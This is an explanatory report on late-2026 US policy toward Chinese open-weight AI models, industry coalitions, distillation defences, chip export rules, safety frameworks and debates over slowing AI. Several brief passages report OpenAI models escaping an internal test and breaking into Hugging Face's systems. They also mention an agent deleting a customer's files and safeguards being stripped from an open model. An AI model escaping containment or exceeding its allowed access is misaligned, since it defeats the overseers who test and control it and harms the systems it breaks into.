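The government had not adopted a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by early December 2026. The table shows the status of the main ideas at that time.

| Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| General ban on American companies using Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Blacklisting developers for distillation | Threatened in July; none listed by mid-October |
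| Government safety tests before release | Voluntary, and not applied to Chinese open-weight models |
| Ban on federal use of Chinese models | Before Congress |
| Limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

The administration turned to American models after the industry's protests in July. In early August it told American companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. The framework relied on developers' cooperation, which officials could not expect from companies in a rival country. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Government researchers can still test such models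 after their release, as they did with K3, but by then people can already download them.

Anthropic meanwhile made distillation harder on its own service. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October it stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and began looking for coordinated copying. Anthropic said these and other measures had reduced the amount of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government intervention.

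Chinese developers had been able to use American chips without importing them by renting them in foreign data centres. The strongest government measure was a Commerce Department rule to restrict this, issued on 16 November and effective three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule limits sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

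The rule and the defences against distillation may slow Chinese releases considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans. Zhipu had intended to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but better safeguards against distillation contributed to a delay, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu partly worked around the problem with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, a model with 750 billion weights that it said could match models three or four times as large.

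Chip controls take effect before a model exists, so they can work where a ban on downloads might not. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right points. But chip controls slow harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones. Both sides in the July dispute got some of what they wanted. The letter's signatories avoided a ban, and Amodei got tighter chip controls but not mandatory testing.

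Congress was considering limits on the government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using them or buying software that relies on them. An American company that built a product on Qwen could still sell it to a bank but not to a federal agency. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose similar limits on the Pentagon, including on models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Officials would struggle to enforce the limits on derived models, because people can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products.

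The House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer. They found that American companies were already using Chinese models widely, often in ways that outsiders could not easily trace. They also warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. As an example of misuse, they cited attacks that autumn on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are more direct evidence of harm than a test score, but they don't show whether the attacker would have failed without that model.

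The committees' recommendations include sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit copying and building an American alternative. The committees found that no American open-weight model could compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Nvidia was already trying to change this. It had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a member of the Nemotron Coalition. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The company said it expected its product plans to continue uninterrupted.

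## Do companies really fall into two camps?

The two labels fit only a few companies well. IBM and Hugging Face have consistently supported open weights, and Anthropic has stayed out of every open-weight coalition. But half of the ten companies most involved in the dispute have joined or signed something on both sides. Nine of the ten have published the weights of at least one language model, and Anthropic appears to be the only exception.

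### Who belongs to what

The table compares the ten companies' positions on four lists. The first column comes from the AI Alliance's founding list of December 2023. Some of the seven companies that were not founders may have joined since, because by July 2026 the AI Alliance had more than 200 members but named only ten on its membership page, including IBM, Meta and Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the same six members that the Forum had in May 2024. The letter column covers signatures up to 3 August 2026, and the last column shows the Open Secure AI Alliance's list in late October.

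| Company | AI Alliance | Frontier Model Forum | July 2026 letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Co-founder | No | Yes, 24 July | Yes |
| Meta | Co-founder | Yes, since May 2024 | Yes, 24 July | No |
| Hugging Face | Founding member | No | Yes, 24 July | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not a founder | No | Yes, 24 July (organiser) | Yes (organiser) |
| Mistral | Not a founder | No | Yes, 24 July | Yes |
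| Microsoft | Not a founder | Founder, July 2023 | Yes, 24 July | Yes |
| Amazon | Not a founder | Yes, since May 2024 | Yes, by 28 July | Yes |
| Google | Not a founder | Founder, July 2023 | Yes, 25–26 July | No |
| OpenAI | Not a founder | Founder, July 2023 | Yes, 25–26 July | No |
| Anthropic | Not a founder | Founder, July 2023 | No | No |

If the Forum counts as the closed side and the other three columns as the open side, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both sides. IBM, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Mistral are only on the open side, and Anthropic is only on the closed side.

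This count depends heavily on the letter, which was easy to sign and did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Without it, Google and OpenAI would be on the closed side only, and seven of the ten companies would be on only one side. Meta is the only company known to have joined both of the original coalitions.

Amazon and Microsoft both joined the new alliance and gave it software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, and Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. The member list does not include Google, but it does include Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

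The two camps looked much clearer on the day the letter appeared. James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was not quite right, because one of them, Microsoft, already sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Within two days, Google and OpenAI had signed too.

Forum membership is also an imperfect sign that a company favors closed models, since the Forum's rules don't stop members from publishing weights. A company could join to exchange warnings about jailbreaks and still release open models. The table is therefore better evidence that companies are willing to work with both groups than that they hold contradictory views.

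### Where the two sides already work together

Several other organisations include companies from both sides. The broadest is a consortium that the US government formed in February 2024 to help its new AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and tests. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, listed nine of the ten companies among the first members, all except Mistral. The Frontier Model Forum also joined, as did MLCommons and Partnership on AI, both founding members of the AI Alliance. The AI Alliance itself was not on the list.

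The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The consortium continued as the NIST AI Consortium, and NIST's October 2026 list still included eight of the ten companies. Hugging Face had left, along with other developers of open models such as EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI and Stability AI. But Accenture and Bank of America had also left, so the departures are weak evidence of a dispute over openness.

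In July 2024 seven of the ten companies helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops shared tools and guidance for protecting AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founders, but not Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face. The members' plans included studying the security risks of building on another organisation's model. Many businesses use open models because training their own would cost too much, so this work by closed developers could make open models safer to use.

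The Open Secure AI Alliance has a similar technical purpose, and Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to both groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined only the earlier one, so they evidently don't object to sharing security tools. They may have stayed out of the newer alliance because it also launched with a political request. In the launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A company that was unsure about that request might still be willing to share a tool for checking an agent's permissions.

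MLCommons brings competitors together to design the MLPerf tests, which compare how quickly different computers train and run AI models. Chip makers want results that customers will trust, and a test they all helped design is more credible than one that a single company wrote to suit its own product. Facebook (now Meta), Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the founding members of MLCommons in 2020, long before the current dispute over weights.

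The Agentic AI Foundation is more ambitious, because companies hand over software they built. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with three projects, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs and data. Meta did not join at launch. The foundation had 190 members by May 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026).

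In October 2026 the foundation took over four more projects, as Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reported:

- OpenAI's Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to models, which makes it easier to switch between providers;
- Anthropic's Agent Skills, a standard way to package instructions, examples and scripts for an agent;
- Hugging Face's OpenEnv, which makes it easier to change the system that trains a model in simulated environments;
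- Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which helps developers manage those environments and connect the agents inside them to other applications.

Anthropic had accused Alibaba of large-scale covert distillation earlier that year, but both companies contributed software to the same foundation on the same day. They could because the foundation doesn't require its members to agree about open weights. A standard for connecting an agent to a calendar works equally well with open and closed models.

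### Which companies gain when models are cheap?

What each company sells helps explain some of the disagreement. Two products are complements if people use them together, as they use printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other, so a company gains when the price of a complement to its product falls.

Suppose four hospitals want an AI system to summarise medical records. They would pay up to $100,000, $90,000, $60,000 and $40,000 a year. Each system needs $30,000 of computing, and the developer of a closed model charges another $50,000 for access. Then someone releases an equally good model for free.

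| | Closed model only | Free open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Total price per hospital | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Hospitals that buy | 2 | 4 |
| Revenue from computing | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Revenue from model access | $100,000 | $0 |

The seller of computing doubles its revenue, and the model developer loses all of its revenue. The seller could also raise its price to $55,000, keep three of the four customers and collect $165,000. In practice, customers still pay for closed models that are better or more convenient, but free models still tend to shift revenue from model developers to sellers of computing.

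Nvidia fits this pattern well. Axios compared chip makers, which benefit from every additional model that needs their hardware, to companies that sell picks and shovels. Nvidia offers free models for language, robots, self-driving cars, weather forecasting and biology, any of which could attract new customers for its chips. It also gives away TensorRT-LLM, software that makes language models run faster on its processors. But it keeps much of CUDA proprietary. CUDA is the software platform that ties many programs to Nvidia's chips and so protects its main business.

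IBM sells consulting and business software. A bank that saves money on a model has more to spend on installing it, connecting it to old databases and training staff. Free weights therefore help IBM even when another company's model is better than IBM's own Granite series. Microsoft can rent out computers to run an open model or a closed one, so it also gains from a wider choice of models. But its large stake in OpenAI makes its interests more mixed than IBM's.

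OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models. Axios noted that both were preparing to go public in 2026 and that a larger supply of open models could reduce their profits. It also said restrictions might hurt them, because higher prices could slow the adoption of AI. A closed developer may therefore want some cheap open models that attract new users but aren't good enough to replace its own.

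Closed developers also give away complements of their own. Free tools for connecting agents to other software make a paid model more useful, which helps explain why Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol. The benefit to OpenAI of Open Responses is less certain. OpenAI based the standard on its existing interface, so a program that follows it can switch to or from OpenAI with equal ease.

This explanation has several gaps. It does not predict that OpenAI and Google would sign Nvidia's letter, although signing required little of them and refusing might have looked like support for a ban. Google rents out cloud computers and has its own AI chips, so it has much more reason than OpenAI to favour open models. Amazon has similar reasons and published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, but it is also Anthropic's largest investor and may lose money on that investment if open models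 become good enough.

Mistral is also hard to classify. It sells access to its models but has also published the weights of many, so it has competed with its own products. It can still earn money by hosting and adapting models for businesses, and free releases help a smaller company become known. Although Mistral is famous for open models, it did not publish the weights of Medium 3 when it launched the model in May 2025.

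Nvidia did not join the AI Alliance when IBM and Meta launched it in 2023, even though cheap models were already good for its chip sales. A likely reason is that the Alliance planned to make rival chips easier to use, which would have weakened Nvidia's position. So Nvidia could favour open models and still have a good reason to stay out of the Alliance.

### Meta's reversals

Meta is the hardest company to place because its release policy has changed repeatedly while its main business, advertising, has not. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed platform, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's. Both arguments fit the theory of complements. Meta also released Llama 4 models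 with open weights in April 2025.

Zuckerberg was more cautious that July. In a letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because such systems would raise new safety concerns. Meta then kept the weights of its first Muse Spark models private.

Safety may have been part of the reason, but Meta's spending had also grown. International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) put Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $145 billion. A company spending that much has a stronger incentive to keep its best models to itself, even if its main income comes from advertising.

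In August 2026 Zuckerberg changed course again, announcing that Meta would open Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models, and release several open models called Muse Glimmer. He presented the decision as a way to compete with Chinese developers and opposed restrictions on access to foreign models. He also wanted the US government to remove rules that made it harder for American developers to compete, including restrictions on training data. Looser data rules would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones.

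The International Business Times headline described Muse Spark 1.2 as already open, but the article said only that Meta "will" open it. Later evidence on whether Meta released the weights is indirect. On 3 December, Raschka named Amazon's Ergo the leading American open-weight model, which could mean that Muse Spark 1.2 was still unpublished, scored below Ergo, or was missing from the comparison. The August announcement is good evidence that Meta changed its stated policy, but not that it released the model.

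Meta's coalition memberships are no better a guide to its policy. The company stayed in both the AI Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum through these changes. In June 2025, the month before Zuckerberg's cautious letter, the AI Alliance announced that a Meta representative would co-chair its new trade association.

Whether a company releases a model's weights may depend less on its type of business than on how the model compares with those people can already download. A company that gives away the best model gives up a valuable advantage. It loses much less if a free rival is nearly as good, and it may gain users and outside improvements. This could explain why Meta became more willing to publish a powerful model a few weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But this is only a guess about Meta's motives, and it doesn't explain why Moonshot publishes the weights of its own strongest models.

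OpenAI's history also fits this explanation fairly well. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released the weights in stages, ending with the largest version that November. In 2020 it kept GPT-3, a much stronger model, closed and sold access to it. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that open source was not its highest priority.

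OpenAI published two gpt-oss models that August, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Amazon could immediately offer them to its cloud customers, although Microsoft had been OpenAI's main cloud partner. The release increased OpenAI's reach without giving away its strongest model. Google has done something similar for longer, publishing its Gemma models while selling access to the more capable Gemini series.

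### Companies, products or policy questions?

"Open" and "closed" describe products much better than companies. At any given time, the public either can or can't download a model's weights. A developer may first offer a model as a service and publish the weights months later, so the label can change, but nobody has to guess what the developer believes to apply it. SpaceX's AI division had both open and closed products when it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. It had published the code of its Grok Build coding agent and said that it planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

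Products don't explain lobbying, though. For that it is more useful to ask about one policy at a time, because companies regroup when the question changes:

| Question | Support | Opposition or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| The European Union's code of practice, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI signed | Meta refused |
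| Nvidia's letter against restricting open weights, 2026 | Nine of the ten companies signed | Anthropic did not sign |

OpenAI agreed with Meta about SB 1047, disagreed with it about the European code, and signed the same letter as Meta a year later. Although OpenAI is a closed developer, it favoured stricter rules in only one of these three cases. Anthropic and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, took the most distinctive positions.

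In the letter, NVIDIA and the other signatories supported rigorous evaluation of models but did not mention mandatory tests, so the letter doesn't show what they would accept in future. A company could sign it and, without contradicting itself, support a law requiring every sufficiently powerful model to pass a safety test before release. That company would agree with IBM that governments should not ban open weights, and with Anthropic that governments should sometimes be able to block the release of a particular model.

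## Has the split weakened cooperation on safety?

The split has probably weakened cooperation somewhat, but ordinary competition and the rivalry between the United States and China seem to have weakened it more. The leading closed developers have stronger safety practices than the best-known open-weight developers, and none of the leading Chinese developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But Meta and Nvidia helped shape a safety accord that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and when companies argued about slowing AI down in September 2026, they did not divide into open and closed camps.

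### How rival coalitions could hurt or help

An agreement among closed developers does not bind anyone else. If the Forum's six members agreed not to release models with a certain level of capability in biology, and Moonshot then published the weights of such a model, the agreement would achieve little.

Rival groups can also duplicate work, and may be about to do so with incident reports. The Forum's members exchange information privately, the Open Secure AI Alliance is designing its own exchange, and the planned Standards Authority would set reporting standards. If something like the July attack on Hugging Face happened again, OpenAI would know how its models had escaped the test, and Hugging Face would know what they did after breaking in. If each company reported only to its own group, neither group would get a full account.

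Mistrust makes these problems harder to fix. In 2023, IBM's head of government affairs called warnings about open-source AI "regulatory capture", and in July 2026 critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. A company that suspects a rival's motives may reject even its good safety proposals.

On the other hand, the AI Alliance includes universities and small firms that could not join the Forum, and it works on problems such as bias and privacy that the Forum mostly does not address. Rivals also have a reason to challenge each other's claims. The July dispute produced some useful concessions. The signatories of Nvidia's letter acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed a ban.

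These benefits have been modest so far. The Alliance's safety guide seems to have attracted little attention, and neither coalition appears to check the other's work systematically. Including both sides in discussions also doesn't stop large companies from settling matters among themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House about a framework for reviewing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework private, which displeased smaller labs.

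### What became of the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including some from each side of the split, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Mistral and Zhipu among the signatories. Meta and xAI also signed. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

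The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not bring a model's risks below that level, it was not supposed to develop or release the model, whether open-weight or closed.

Most leading closed developers eventually published a framework. All six Forum members had one by February 2026, and xAI has also published one. The open-weight developers did worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline, and advised Mistral to publish a full one. Zhipu has since helped write the open-weight risk framework that appeared in November. The index did not assess IBM.

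Legislation may have influenced companies more than the Seoul promises did. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

The promise to hold back dangerous models has fared worse, even among the companies with the best frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. All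 four companies belong to the Forum, so it is hard to blame the retreat on a rival coalition.

### How open-weight and closed developers compare

For the index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

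| Developer | Best known for | Forum member | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Yes | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Closed models | Yes, through Google | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
| Meta | Both | Yes | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Open weights | No | 0.88 (D−) | D− | C− |
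| Alibaba Cloud | Open weights | No | 0.87 (D−) | D− | C− |
| xAI | Both | No | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | No | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | Open weights | No | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Forum membership fits the ranking more closely than openness does. All four members scored above 1.3, and all five non-members scored below 0.9. The three developers best known for closed models average 2.32 and the four best known for open weights average 0.64, but xAI, which sells access to closed models, finished behind Zhipu and Alibaba.

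Forum members' higher scores do not show that the Forum made them safer. A company has to publish safety guidelines before it can join, so the Forum selects companies that would score well anyway. Ten of the 37 indicators also concern information sharing, so a company could take sensible precautions and still get a low score for publishing little about them. The gap nearly disappears in some areas, and Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms.

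Meta is the closest thing to a test of how Forum membership affects an open-weight developer. It joined in 2024, later published a framework, and rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest index. But it had also promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and it kept the weights of its first Muse Spark models private, so nobody can tell how much the Forum contributed.

The index has other limits. It leaves out Nvidia and Moonshot, which makes some of the strongest open-weight models. Its evidence predates Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, which might have improved the company's grade. The institute is also an advocate, and called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. But its views don't seem to have made it generous to closed developers. No company got better than a C+ overall, and the highest grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI,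 was a D+.

### The developers outside the Forum

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu make most of the strongest open-weight models, and none belongs to the Forum. Only Zhipu was among the 16 original Seoul signatories, and it is not in the Open Secure AI Alliance. The four companies may exchange safety information through Chinese organisations, which would not appear on Western membership lists. The index's reviewers thought the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

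Mistral is also outside the Forum, but it belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance. If that group's proposed incident exchange starts work, Mistral will be able to share its failures and learn from those of other members. It would still miss what the Forum's members tell each other about dangerous capabilities.

Suppose OpenAI discovers that a new model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a virus. Under the Forum's agreement, OpenAI can warn Anthropic, Google and Meta, which can then test their own models for the same ability. Zhipu would not get the warning through the Forum. It may need the warning more, because it can't recall weights it has published.

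Openness is probably not the main reason the Chinese developers are missing from the Forum, which admitted Meta while Llama's weights were public. Chinese companies would face other obstacles. For example, the US has imposed trade restrictions on Zhipu, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of secretly copying Claude. American companies might hesitate to describe a dangerous capability to a Chinese rival even if that rival kept all its weights private. Mistral doesn't face these political obstacles, but its index score suggests it might struggle to meet the Forum's safety conditions. It may also never have applied.

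Zhipu and Moonshot have both adopted stronger precautions without joining the Frontier Model Forum. Developers can learn about such precautions from published research, but not about confidential near misses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, companies from both sides of the split signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. The companies promised internal controls, internal audits, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

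Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Anthropic signed, though it had declined to sign Huang's letter on open weights two months earlier. Companies can evidently accept a safety proposal from a rival whose motives they distrust.

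However, the accord was easy to accept because it was one page long, contained no penalties or timetable, and included some steps that some companies were already taking. It may also have suited Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both spent September arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

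Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, although both belong to the Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance. All six companies that signed are American, and none depends mainly on open-weight models for income.

In October the task force that oversees the accord told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the six companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

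- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise even if the audit took years.

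Audits will also be less informative for open-weight models. At Anthropic, an auditor could check every few months whether the company's monitoring catches people who misuse Claude. At Nvidia, an auditor could examine the tests the company ran before publishing a Nemotron model, but could not check how people use the downloaded copies.

Both sides agreed to the accord, but it requires little joint work. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that he thought were driving unsafe decisions.

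### Who wanted to slow down?

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more demanding form of cooperation, which was to slow the growth of frontier capabilities and leave more time for safety research and outside evaluation. DeepTech深科技's *黄仁勋回应AI减速论* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then supported the proposal. Their three companies had signed the July letter defending open weights, so a company could support both open models and slower frontier development.

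Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He considered each company responsible for the safety of its own technology (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026), but accepted that a company might pause over safety concerns (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He argued that market incentives and legal liability were the best safeguards, because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026).

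This argument works best when the customer suffers the harm. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. But a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank has no reason to switch, and the bank had no say in the choice of agent. Liability could give the developer a reason to protect the bank, but Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have created some liability.

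Huang's position hardened over the summer. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By 18 September he wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*) and put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

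*黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (龙, 2026) reports that Huang, at a conference that month, called Amodei's predictions unscientific and irresponsible but thought the safety parts of Amodei's essay deserved serious attention. Huang also defended recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, saying that a company could do this internally as long as it tested the resulting product before release. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to doubt that testing before release is enough, since OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test.

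IBM and the AI Alliance were not prominent in this argument, and their views on pacing are unclear. A slowdown in frontier AI development would affect IBM less than most of the other companies, because its models are relatively small and it earns its money from other businesses.

### Would one coalition have done better?

Companies' positions on pacing follow their commercial interests more closely than they follow their views on open weights. Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, and would probably sell fewer if they all trained models more slowly. Meta was still catching up in September, and a slowdown might have left it behind the leaders whether or not it planned to publish its weights. By mid-October its Muse models had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that coordinated pacing would fail if even one company refused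 to take part.

That problem would exist even if every model were closed. If four labs agreed to delay their next models by three months and a fifth did not, the fifth could win their customers. Each of the four would therefore have a reason to break the agreement or refuse to join it. The same pressure helps explain why some developers made their pledges to pause depend on what their competitors do.

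Open-weight models could also make a pause by closed developers less effective. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. If all the closed developers stopped improving their models for six months and Moonshot continued at its previous pace, it would catch up after about three months. Anyone could then download a model as capable as the best closed ones. But Moonshot might slow down too, because it would have no new American models to distill and less access to American chips.

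If Moonshot published such a model before agreeing to pause, it could not take back the weights. Merging the Forum with the AI Alliance would probably not solve this, because Moonshot would still have to agree to the pause.
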